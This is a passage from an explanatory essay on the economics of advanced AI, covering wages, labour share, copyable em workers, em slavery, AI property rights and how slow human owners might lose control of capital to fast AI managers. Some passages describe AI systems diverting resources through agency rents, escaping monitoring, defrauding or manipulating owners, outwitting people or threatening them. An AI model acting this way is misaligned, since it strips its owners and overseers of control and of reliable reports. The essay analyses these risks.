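This is a good reason to expect wages to fall eventually, but not to expect it within a century, because the physical limits may be thousands of years away. Barnett's probabilities are therefore personal guesses informed by a model. They also allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer humans, and a period when people do not trust AI to manage things. In a comment on Trammell's post, Barnett agreed that he and Trammell had identified almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages. They differ mainly in how likely they think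 those conditions are.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from writers who study how technology has raised living standards. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that people have feared replacement by machines for hundreds of years, if not thousands. Others object that Barnett treats AI as extra labour rather than as a new kind of equipment. Looms and freight trains also replaced many workers, yet wages rose, partly because the machines needed operators and partly because cheaper goods led to new industries. These writers expect something similar from AI, with a programmer, for instance, directing a team of AI programmers.

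Trammell and Korinek treat AI as capital throughout and still find conditions under which wages fall, so classifying AI as equipment does not settle whether it will raise wages. A loom raised the value of a weaver's time because it was useless without her, but a machine that can also do her part does not. New industries will not help her much either if machines can do the new jobs as well.

The progress writers' claims about the transition are better supported. Trammell and Korinek consider it a robust result that partial automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot yet do. They discuss a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise and later fall to a low level, but add that the final level depends on a modelling choice that cannot be settled with data. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* also predicts that wages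 may change direction. In its model, AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so it takes over thinking jobs first and pushes people towards physical ones, where their work may be worth more for a while.

Another reply to Barnett is that a civilisation near the limits of technology would be so rich that worrying about wages would be silly. This is true for everyone who shares in the wealth. Barnett largely agrees, and expects investments, welfare and charity to keep most people comfortable. He and two colleagues later made the same case at length in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). None of them claims that a person could live on such wages without property or support.

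### Whether labour's share must vanish

Wages and salaries have long made up roughly 60 per cent of income in industrial economies. Labour's share can fall while wages rise. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share contributed 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it reduced labour's share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that labour's share falls once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds one, but wages fall only above a higher value.

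Labour's share of income still matters for the security of human owners and workers, since it shows how much of the economy depends on people's work. It might stay high if even one essential kind of work cannot be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which machines do all mental work but cannot do some necessary physical task. If physical work accounts for 30 per cent of the value of output in that model, labour's share stays at 30 per cent however much computing power there is.

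People may also want humans to do some things that machines can do equally well. A concertgoer might insist on a human pianist, and factories cannot produce more humans. Human labour is then itself a fixed factor, and part of the pianist's wage is rent.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how powerful a mild preference of this kind could be. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is:

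u = 10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K is the quantity of goods from machines and L is the quantity of human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person doesn't seem to have a strong preference for human work. If everyone always gets one unit of human services while machine goods rise from 1 unit per person to 5 and then to 10, labour's share of spending rises from 9 per cent to 52 and then to 99. This happens because human services stay as scarce as before, while people end up with so many machine goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

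Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines will keep making new kinds of goods. New goods such as cars and smartphones have kept singers' share of income negligible. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 could have predicted otherwise, expecting that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, although plenty of people still love it.

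He adds that human services take up the customer's time, so even a free ticket to a mediocre play is a bad deal for someone who could spend the evening on far better machine-made entertainment. Other scarce things, including land, will also compete for people's money. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent.

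The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful about human work. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that spending will shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's or service's value comes from the person providing it. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that performers are a misleading example of this sector. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI, yet patients might pay extra to hear the result from her. In one of his experiments, people paid real money for an art print and valued it much more highly if a human had made it. The premium for the human-made print shrank considerably when they learned that there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect the price of the AI print.

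That experiment shows that the preference exists, but not that it would survive the arrival of many new machine-made goods. Imas says economists lack the data to know, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved across most kinds of work. Trammell agrees that the outcome is uncertain. He also warns that labour's share of income might hold up only because a few star entertainers earn enormous sums, in which case the typical worker's share would still collapse.

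## Who receives the surplus when workers can be copied

Most growth models treat a machine as equipment, so whatever it earns goes to its owner. In talks in 2018 and 2019, Anton Korinek presented a model in which machines can keep their earnings and spend them on making more machines. This lets him compare an economy in which people own all the AI workers with one in which those workers are legally free. At one extreme, no one's income differs between the two economies.

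### Korinek's Malthusian frontier

Economists usually say that people consume and that machines receive investment. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both in the same way. People use up food and housing, machines use up electricity and spare parts, and both supply labour. A group that receives more than it needs for upkeep grows:

L′ = G(x) · L

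L is the labour a group supplies now, L′ is its labour in the next period, and x is the resources it receives per unit of labour. G(x) is the growth factor those resources support. Subsistence is the x at which G(x) equals 1, so the group neither grows nor shrinks. The machines don't have to be conscious for this to apply, as Korinek (2018) pointed out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*; even a computer virus takes up resources.

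Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, used American national accounts to estimate how much people and machines each receive. In the second quarter of 2018, people's consumption ran at $13.9 trillion a year, or 68 per cent of output. Investment, which he counted as going to machines, ran at $3.6 trillion, or 18 per cent. The machine figure is very rough because it includes houses, and Korinek thinks it leaves out most spending on AI because companies record that as an ordinary business expense.

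In the model, humans and machines both depend on a fixed supply of land and energy. The *Malthusian frontier* is the set of all pairs of human and machine population sizes that this supply can support in the long run without waste. Everyone on the frontier lives at subsistence, because a group that received more would still be growing.

At the human end of the frontier, the human population is as large as it can be. Machines receive only their subsistence cost, while people receive their wages and all the rent. At the machine end, machines receive all the rent and people receive at most their wages.

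In an all-human economy where output just covers subsistence, an added machine produces at least as much as it uses only if (1 − α) · A_m / s_m is at least as large as A_h / s_h. Here α is land's share of output, A is the productivity of a machine (m) or a human (h), and s is its subsistence cost. The hypothetical island from the growth models meets this condition. Land there earns a third of output, a machine costs $10 a day, and an equally productive person needs $25. With productivity set to 1, the left side is about 0.067 and the right side is 0.04.

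Without machines, the island's population could grow to about 1.7 million people. With machines, and with people receiving all the rent, the island could support 2.7 million people and 5.3 million machines. If machines received all the rent instead, the island would have 27 million machines and no people, because the wage would be $6.67 a day, too little for people to live on. The machines could survive on that wage because each would also receive $3.33 a day in rent.

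Such an economy would work without human customers, since machines would buy electricity and hardware from one another. Korinek considers it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand. "An economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible," he told the Darden School of Business. Alexander's story of companies that trade only with each other is therefore at least consistent with standard economics.

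People may stop multiplying before they become poor. If the island's population stays at 1,000, each person at the human end receives $40,000 a day in rent. So the human end is best read as a limit on how many people the island's income could support.

Two legal arrangements are equally consistent with this outcome for humans. People may own the machines and pay for their upkeep, or the machines may be legally free, sell their labour for exactly what it costs to stay running, and own nothing else. Korinek calls these free machines "emancipated but broke". The island's income figures would be the same under either arrangement.

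For a case between these two extremes, suppose machines own half of the island and its 1,000 people own the rest. Each machine still gets only $10 a day, $8 in wages and $2 in rent, because machines that got more would make more copies. The rent they receive supports more machines, so their population rises from 8 million to 15.6 million, while each person's rent falls from $40,000 to about $31,000 a day.

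Korinek lists several ways some of the surplus might go to machines instead of humans. Machines might start with some property, or accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. They might also outwit people or use force.

### When humans survive in the long run

Korinek then supposed that machine productivity keeps growing. He concluded that the number of humans and the amount an extra human worker can produce both shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds.

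His example of this process is the horse. Horses and people benefited from each other for many centuries, until tractors replaced horses on farms and the American horse population collapsed. A horse's work was no longer worth the land that grew its feed. Similarly, increasingly productive machines can drive up the price of land and energy until a person's wage no longer buys enough food.

People escape this if they stay at the human end of the frontier, which Korinek equates with AI systems having no property rights. Better machines then raise the rents people collect, even if human labour is worth nothing.

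They also escape if machines use none of the fixed factors that go into human goods. For example, AI systems might run entirely on energy from places where nobody could grow food. This is hard to arrange on Earth, because a field that grows wheat could hold solar panels instead.

The remaining exception applies if machines need some product that requires human labour. If every data centre needed a human technician, for instance, growth in the machine population would raise technicians' wages. But higher wages would also increase the gain from automating the technicians' work.

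Korinek's slides give this result without a proof, and the condition about property rights seems stricter than necessary. The 1,000 islanders who keep half the land remain very rich, and better machines make them richer. For humans to die out, they would have to keep losing land or live on wages alone. Governments could prevent this with some of the policies Korinek proposes, such as paying everyone a regular subsistence income or creating a "human reservation" of property that only humans may hold.

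### Owned, indebted and self-owning workers

The frontier describes an economy that has finished growing. While the economy is still growing, workers earn more than they cost. An AI accountant, for example, might earn $40 a day and cost $10 a day to run. The workers' legal status could affect who gets the difference.

If a company owns the accountant, it pays the $10 and keeps the other $30 of the $40 fee, until competition from rival companies' copies pushes the fee down to $10.

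An indebted accountant, like the copies in Hanson's 1994 essay, owns itself but owes money for its hardware. If thousands of equally good minds compete for loans, lenders can demand nearly all of the $30, but if only a few minds can do the job, lenders have to compete for them by offering better terms. Hanson noted that the loan might work more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. He also noted that the lender might be the mind that made the copy, in which case a worker would receive the surplus, but as an investor.

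A self-owning accountant without debts keeps the $30 at first, but it still needs a computer. If computers are scarce, another copy can offer $15 a day for the same machine, and the next can offer $20. Because the supply of copies is unlimited, bidding continues until the computer's owner collects nearly all of the $40. High rents encourage companies to build more computers, which brings the cost of running a copy back down to $10. More copies then enter the market, and the fee falls to $10 as well.

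In all three cases, the surplus ends up with customers, who pay less for accounting, and with the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land with a good power supply. What happens on the way there depends on what is hard to copy:

| What is scarce | Owned worker | Indebted worker | Self-owning worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill itself | Owner gains | Worker and lender share the gain | Worker gains |
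| Hardware | Hardware owner gains | Hardware owner gains | Hardware owner gains |
| Only land and other fixed factors | Landowner gains | Landowner gains | Landowner gains |

A worker that is allowed to own property can also become an owner of capital. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson's view that the typical copy would have an income near subsistence, but that an upload who limited its copying "might turn an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth". In this scenario, a small group of rich copies would live on their savings, much as human rentiers do, alongside a huge number of poor copies.

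### Copy clans and other ways to keep a surplus

Workers with a rare skill can keep their surplus only if they limit their own numbers. Hanson suggested that a family of copies might do this to control prices. Suppose one family contains every em able to certify aircraft designs, and each copy costs $10 a day to run. Customers would hire 10,000 copies at $10 a day each, or 5,000 at $60. The family would make no surplus with 10,000 copies, but $250,000 a day with 5,000.

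Each member has a strong incentive to break the limit. A copy that secretly makes 1,000 copies of itself pushes the fee down to $50, and the clan's total surplus falls to $240,000. But the new copies bring in $40,000 a day above their running costs, and their maker may get most of it. Hanson therefore expected some families to make copying decisions centrally instead of leaving them to individual copies. Other families might manage with informal pressure.

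Rival clans are harder to control. A second clan that learns to certify aircraft can charge $55 and take the first clan's customers. The cost of training gives the first clan some protection. If training costs $50 million, the first clan earns that back in 200 days, while a newcomer that expects a price war might never earn it back. Part of the high fee then pays for training rather than being pure surplus.

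Most skills would probably not be this rare, and Hanson expected most ems to earn only a few times their running costs. But even a small surplus per copy can make a large clan rich. If a billion copies each save $1 a day, their clan can invest $1 billion a day. Hanson expected the members of a clan to act together in finance and wage negotiations, so a clan could have economic power even if its individual copies were poor.

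An AI worker might also keep some surplus because its employer cannot watch it closely. Economists call such income an agency rent. A plumber who knows more about the pipes than the homeowner can charge for an extra hour, and a very capable machine might similarly direct resources to its own purposes. Korinek gives "machine agency rents" as one reason an economy might leave the human end of his frontier. He sees technology companies' growing savings as a possible early sign of these rents, but the evidence is weak because the savings still legally belong to companies with human shareholders.

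In a comment on a July 2016 Econlib post by Caplan, Peter McCluskey argued that ems could be very hard for their owners to monitor. If ems think about a thousand times as fast as humans and an owner checks on ordinary ems once a day, each em works for about three subjective years between checks. McCluskey compared these ems to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers might work for millennia between checks, and he doubted that a company under tight human control could compete with one that let its em managers decide for themselves.

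Current AI systems may have no use for the extra income from an agency rent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay does not readily work on an AI without self-interest, and that AI agents often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that fines and asset seizures will influence any competent AI agent whose goals they affect, and presents a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. An AI that responds to fines could presumably also find a use for extra income.

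### Whether ems would be slaves

Caplan and Hanson argued in 2016 about which of these arrangements an em economy would have. Caplan expected a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. He thought most people would not see ems as human and the law would follow public opinion. In *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on Bet On It, he predicted people would treat ems almost like characters in a video game.

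People would also choose which brains to copy. Caplan, quoted in Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, expected them to choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". A docile slave is more profitable than a defiant one because the owner spends nothing on frightening it.

In the July post, Caplan argued that employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that reason. An owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives to do their best, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it did worse. Caplan doesn't think ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome in which humans are fabulously rich and nobody suffers.

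Hanson answered that threats are a poor way to get good work. When Caplan pointed out in their June exchange on Econlib that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely, Hanson replied that those regimes' slaves were not known for high productivity. He did not rule out em slavery, but said there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves.

Hanson then read some of the economic literature on slavery and summarised it in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the rights to control a worker's pain, actions and income are separate, and that owners have combined them in different ways. On plantations and in mines, owners controlled nearly everything. Household slaves often had some discretion and could earn a little money, and slaves in southern American cities commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of what they earned. Hanson compared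 the last arrangement to a debt, because these slaves could mostly choose their own jobs and homes.

Full control works best when the job is simple and the owner can easily see how hard someone is working. Hanson expected most em jobs to be complex, so that an unwilling worker could do a lot of damage, and concluded that for such jobs "debt should be good enough". An em that could not pay its bills could also run more slowly instead of selling itself. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a tenth of the speed it needs about a tenth of the income.

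Some of Hanson's other arguments are weaker. He said in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so volunteers would agree to them only if they expected decent treatment. This does not protect designed AI, which needs no volunteers, or ems whose files someone has stolen. His 1994 essay warned that pirates might put millions of illegal copies to work as slaves. He also conceded that if slavery were legal, a single productive enslaved em could be copied to fill every job that suited slavery.

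His historical figures are also unreliable. Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and that they made up about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in this review were wrong. The figure for the South is certainly too low, since the 1860 census counted nearly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved.

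The best argument against expecting mass em slavery draws on an idea from the economist Evsey Domar. When land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high wages, so landowners gain a lot by forcing people to work. But forced labour costs about as much as free labour when workers are so plentiful that wages barely cover subsistence. A reader of Hanson's post applied this to ems. If an em earns only 0.1 per cent more than it costs, monitoring that adds 0.1 per cent to those costs uses up the owner's entire gain. Hanson likewise expects in his book that low em wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

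*The Economics of Labor Coercion* finds that Domar's idea is incomplete. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it can also give workers better alternatives elsewhere, which discourages it. An AI worker has a very poor alternative if its only one is deletion.

Domar's argument also applies only once wages are low. When an em lawyer costs $10 a day and earns $400, an owner can gain $390 a day by enslaving her, enough to pay for many guards and lobbyists. The incentive is therefore strongest in the early years, when governments would be writing the first laws about ems. Later, if owners have selected docile workers who need no guards, slavery may cost no more than hiring free workers, and it could continue because nobody has much reason to change the law. Bostrom's position, as *Superintelligence 18* summarises it, falls between those of Caplan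 and Hanson. He thought AI minds might be much like slaves without literally being slaves, perhaps because someone had selected them to like it.

Caplan and Hanson both expected human owners to start out rich, but they disagreed about whether ems could own wealth too. "Humans own ems, ems own nothing," Caplan wrote in the Bet On It post *Hanson's Predictions*. He also saw no reason for his robot-like ems to form clans, so any surplus from a rare skill would go to the human owner. Hanson expected human wealth to become a small fraction of the total, partly because his free ems can save and invest.

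### Wages for AIs and income for their developers

The law currently gives AI systems the status that Caplan predicted for ems. *Against Coercion* (2026) says the companies that own these systems will probably not want to recognise that the systems have rights. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* calls the position of AIs "functionally equivalent to slavery", because AIs cannot choose their work, earn an income or own property.

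Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing this by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can, mainly because they think this would make violent conflict less likely. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, written for the Windfall Trust, they also argue on economic grounds that workers who keep what they earn try harder, invent more and move to the jobs where they are most useful. They cite an estimate by Markevich and Zhuravskaya that the end of serfdom raised Russian industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent.

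This evidence may not apply to AI. A freed serf had a family to feed and could work harder to feed it better. An AI will behave similarly only if it has goals that money can advance. Salib and Goldstein assume it will have such goals, because they expect advanced AI to be partly misaligned, meaning it sometimes pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a company successfully trains an AI to work hard, paying it a wage does little to make it work harder.

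A free AI could also leave its developer with no way to recover the cost of training. Salib and Goldstein answer that developers could receive a share of what their AIs earn. They do not set a percentage, and how much developers receive would also depend heavily on how the law defines earnings.

Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to train, and a million copies each earn $40 a day and cost $10 a day to run. If the developer receives the whole surplus, it recovers the training cost in about a month. If competition has pushed the fee down to $11, recovery takes almost three years, even ignoring interest. At $10 there is no surplus, so even a 100 per cent share of it is worth nothing.

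If each copy instead owes its developer 20 per cent of its gross earnings, it has to charge at least $12.50 a day to cover its $10 running costs. Even at that minimum, the developer receives $2.50 a day from each copy. But a rival AI that owes nothing can do the same work for $10 and take its customers. The payment therefore lasts only if rivals cannot match the skill, or if the law imposes a similar charge on all of them. Customers and landowners would then bear much of the cost, through higher prices and lower rents.

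A fixed debt has a similar weakness. If a million copies split the training bill, each owes $1,000. Once a copy has repaid its share, it can make new copies that owe nothing, and these can undercut the copies still in debt. A lender would probably insist on limiting copying until every copy had paid. The lender would then control the supply of workers, just as a copy clan or a company that owned the model would.

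A developer that owns its AI outright still faces all of these problems. It loses its surplus once rivals can supply equally good workers at cost, and it will hesitate to spend a billion dollars on training if it expects that to happen quickly. AI rights deprive the developer only of the surplus it would have earned before rivals caught up, or for as long as its model had a skill that no rival could copy.

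Salib and Goldstein think that faster growth would eventually compensate people for the resources that free AIs consume. In their example, free AIs consume half of all resources, so people gain once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If AI rights raised growth from 20 to 25 per cent a year, the economy would reach that point in about 17 years. If they raised it from 5 to 6 per cent, it would take about 73 years. The calculation assumes that the AIs' share stays at a half. If it rose to three quarters, the economy would have to be four times as large for people to break even.

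That share depends heavily on when the AIs become free. If a million AI accountants gain property rights while they still earn $40 a day and hardware is cheap, they could together save about $11 billion in a year and buy land with it. If they gain the same rights after their earnings have fallen to $10 a day, they have nothing to save, and people keep all the land.

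## What happens to slow owners in a fast economy

People's share of wealth could shrink even if they own all the land and shares when AI workers arrive and nobody takes anything by force. The managers who run the economy may think far faster than its owners, and a fast-growing economy keeps creating wealth that nobody owned before. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of both effects, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions.

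### Supervision at a thousand times human speed

An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, the typical speed in Hanson's scenario, experiences about 2.7 years in a day. While an owner sleeps for eight hours, her AI managers work for eleven months of their time. If she then spends ten minutes reading their report, another week passes for them.

A slow owner is much like the owner of a ship on one of McCluskey's long voyages, who could only choose a captain he trusted, offer him part of the profit and count the cargo when the ship came home. In the same comment on Econlib, McCluskey wondered what would stop ems from starting their own companies and growing rich before humans could react. If the economy doubles every month, it will be about 4,000 times as large by the time a legislature that takes a year to pass a law has finished.

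Property law also has to last much longer. Someone who retires at 40 and lives to 90 needs her property rights to survive 50 human years, or 50,000 years of AI experience. The oldest surviving law code, from the Sumerian city of Ur, is about 4,100 years old, and fast minds would live through that much time in about four human years. For a legal system to have even odds of lasting 50,000 years, its chance of collapsing in any one of those years could be no more than about 1 in 72,000.

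War destroyed a substantial part of the productive capital in nine of the 16 countries that Bernstein and Arnott (2003) compared over the twentieth century in *Earnings Growth*. If such disasters struck as often per year of AI experience, a country would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting through a single human year unharmed.

That figure is almost certainly too pessimistic. The same two world wars hit most of the nine countries, so the countries' losses should not be counted as nine separate disasters. Wars also need steel and fuel, which do not arrive sooner because someone thinks faster. A slow owner should worry most about dangers to property that depend mainly on thinking time, such as someone finding a gap in a contract or planning a fraud.

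### How an ownership share shrinks

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that human owners will probably lose most of their share of the economy even if everything stays peaceful. Whenever the economy grows, some of the new wealth goes to newcomers, who invest it and gain a claim on later growth. The old owners' share therefore keeps shrinking as the economy grows.

Suppose owners keep a fraction q of their share each time the economy doubles, and total wealth grows in step with output. After n doublings:

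share = starting share × qⁿ

wealth = starting wealth × (2q)ⁿ

If q is 99 per cent and the economy doubles every month, people who start out owning everything own 89 per cent of the economy after one year and 30 per cent after ten. After the first year, they are also about 3,600 times as rich as they were at the start. Ten years of such growth would multiply the economy by about 10^36, which is physically absurd, so the 30 per cent only illustrates the formula. If growth slows, this kind of loss of share slows too.

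| Share kept at each doubling | Share after 12 doublings | Wealth after 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 3,600 times the start |
| 90% | 28% | 1,200 times the start |
| 75% | 3% | 130 times the start |
| 50% | 0.02% | Same as the start |

Owners become poorer in absolute terms only if they keep less than half of their share each time the economy doubles. Millidge thinks 99 per cent is far too generous. He guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today and did no better during the Industrial Revolution. If they capture half of the growth on their holdings, their wealth rises by 50 per cent while the economy doubles, so they keep 75 per cent of their share, as in the 75 per cent row.

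Bernstein and Arnott measured something close to this loss of ownership share. Total American profits kept pace with the economy, but profits per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, because existing companies issued new shares and new companies formed. By late 2001 there were about five and a half shares for every one in 1926. The economy doubled roughly every 20 years, so if someone held the same shares and spent the dividends, her portion of total profits shrank by about a third with each doubling.

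Reinvesting the dividends reversed the result. American stocks returned 6.7 per cent a year after inflation during the twentieth century, while the economy grew by 3.3 per cent. Ignoring taxes and fees, an investor who reinvested every dividend would have ended the century with about 25 times her original share of the economy. If she had spent them all, her dividend income as a share of the economy would have fallen to about 7 per cent of its starting level. Returns exceeded growth in 14 of the 16 countries, so investors who reinvested usually gained, even where there had been a war. They could do this only because other owners spent more, since everyone's shares of the economy must add up to 100 per cent.

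How much owners lose also depends on whether a leak in their share scales with economic growth or with the time AI workers experience. Workers running at a thousand times human speed experience 83 years in a month, so an economy that doubles every month grows by only 0.8 per cent per year of their experience. New shares mostly pay for new companies and equipment, so dilution should scale with growth. Fraud and mismanagement may scale with experienced time instead. If they take 2 per cent of the owners' share per year of AI experience, owners would keep only 19 per cent of their share each month, and their wealth would fall by nearly two thirds even as the economy doubled.

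### Why newcomers capture part of the growth

The capital that people own before a revolution may be the wrong kind afterwards. Europe's aristocrats mostly owned farmland when factories and railways became the best investments. Millidge uses their decline as his main example. The valuable assets of an AI economy might be computing power, AI models or things that nobody has invented yet.

Slow owners cannot easily protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because ordinary index funds hold mainly large, established companies. Much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new companies, which few people can invest in early. Some new companies also need very little outside money, so their founders keep most of the gains.

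This problem has been getting worse. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets, such as secret technology, that small investors cannot easily value. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. AI could help by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap between rich and poor investors' returns will close entirely.

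Millidge also argues that owners cannot charge newcomers the full value of the assets they rent out. A landlord knows roughly what a wheat field yields and can set a farmer's rent accordingly. But she does not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist keeps part of the gain. Investors have a similar problem with founders, who are scarce when an industry is new and can demand good terms.

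The point about founders is weaker if they can be copied, because an investor who can run a thousand copies of a brilliant founder does not have to offer any of them much. Trammell and Patel expect that once entrepreneurs are themselves capital, new fortunes will no longer displace old ones as they do now.

The historical examples also show people losing wealth to other people. The American shareholders lost part of their share to founders and newer shareholders, and the aristocrats lost theirs to industrialists. Wealth passes from humans to AIs only if AIs can own property, or if they control it so completely that the human owner's legal title means little.

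Millidge thinks owners could lose control of their assets well before they lose legal title to them. Someone who owns a tiny share of a thousand companies pays little attention to any of them, while each company's managers think about it all day. AI managers would also be faster and better informed than today's managers, and perhaps better at coordinating with each other.

Hanson is less worried about clever managers. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and typically find that these agents take only a modest amount from the people they work for. He gives the example of a rich child, such as a twelve-year-old king or queen, who needs someone to manage the kingdom and would not obviously be better off with stupid advisers.

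This is reassuring as long as courts can enforce contracts, which most of the models assume. The models also usually assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do. Owners who are a thousand times slower than their managers may not know this, and a manager may be able to ruin them in a way they never imagined, as a regent can ruin a child.

### Loyal managers and patient savers

A slow owner's best defence is a fast manager who is on her side. Paul Christiano (2019) describes the reasoning in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups of equal wealth, each with a loyal AI as capable as the rival. Each group could copy whatever strategy the rival used to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the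 rival, so people together should still have about 99 per cent.

Christiano lists many ways this could fail, and he thinks the most important is that people may not know how to build loyal AIs. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training an AI to writing a contract that cannot cover every case, so the designers cannot be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar say in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that when an agent knows more than its supervisor, this causes losses only if their aims differ.

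People also have weaknesses that a rival AI lacks. The AI could threaten them with a plague, or talk them into giving their money away. People spend on things other than the distant future, too. If they invest only a tenth of their resources in long-term influence, a rival that holds 1 per cent of all resources and invests everything makes about 9 per cent of the total investment.

Wei Dai objected in a comment on Christiano's post that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will lose to one that makes no such mistakes. Christiano replied that the owner should tell her AI to make money for her and make sure she stays in control of it, rather than tell it to start a car company because she has heard that they are profitable. This is good advice if her AI understands what she means by control.

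Faster ems also cost more to run. If an em costs $10 a day to run at human speed, a manager that runs a thousand times as fast costs about $10,000 a day. An islander with $40,000 a day in rent could afford one, but a person with a small pension would have to share one with other people.

High interest rates may give human savers an advantage. In 1994 Hanson suggested that if faster minds can make wealth grow faster, market interest rates will rise with the speed of those minds, and slower people will be much more tempted to save. A return of 100 per cent a month would tempt almost any human, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as less than 1 per cent a year and, with ordinary human impatience, might prefer to spend.

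Designed AIs need not be impatient, however. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and commit their heirs to do the same. People would have a very large advantage because they would start out with nearly all the wealth, but an AI with no desire to spend on things like holidays could be better at saving. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working.

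A falling share is also not always a sign of trouble. An owner whose investments keep pace with the economy, and who spends 1 per cent of her fortune each month, keeps 99 per cent of her share each month, as in the example. At the end of the first year, her monthly spending is about 36 times her original fortune.

### When a smaller share means poverty

Someone who owns a small share of a vast economy can buy many of the things machines make, but she may not be able to afford enough of what machines can't make more of, such as land, because AI companies will be bidding for it too. On the hypothetical island, output and rents both grew 400-fold. Suppose the island has 1,000 acres and a person needs a tenth of an acre for her house and food. Renting that land costs her $10 a day before the machines arrive and $4,000 a day afterwards.

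An owner who lives on $100 a day from shares might spend $10 of it on the land that grows her food. If her income grows 20-fold while the economy and land rents grow 400-fold, her share of the economy falls to a twentieth of what it was. She then has $2,000 a day and can buy far more machine-made goods than before, but she can't afford the land, which now costs $4,000 a day.

If the price of necessities rises in step with the economy, an owner who initially spent a tenth of her income on them is in danger once her share of the economy falls to a tenth of what it was. This takes about 229 doublings of the economy if she keeps 99 per cent of her share each time, 22 if she keeps 90 per cent, and only six if she keeps two thirds, as Bernstein and Arnott's figures imply.

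This danger probably comes late. Trammell and Patel think natural resources' share of income, now about 5 per cent, may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Over that change, resource prices would rise 20 times as much as the economy. People who own the land and energy sources they depend on would be protected, unless they had to pay a tax based on the market price. A public fund or regular payment would protect everyone else only if it kept up with resource prices.

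### Proposals for keeping control of capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce their income. A *universal basic income* gives people cash but little control beyond their votes. With a *sovereign wealth fund*, the state owns shares and can vote as a shareholder. *Universal basic capital* gives each citizen shares of her own, perhaps with limits on selling them.

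The most extreme version also gives citizens a switch that can shut down some of the equipment, much as workers today can go on strike. But a person who takes ten seconds to decide gives a fast AI the equivalent of nearly three hours to respond. The switch would work better if machines stopped automatically unless their owners kept renewing permission.

The case for giving people capital is that governments may become less willing to pay them once nobody needs their work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people. But shares have another advantage over tax-funded payments, because shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Patel explain that this matters in a fast economy because capital can shift quickly to countries with lower taxes. Suppose two countries start with equal capital,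 and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes. That country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if the interest rate is 5 per cent, but after only a year if it is 100 per cent.

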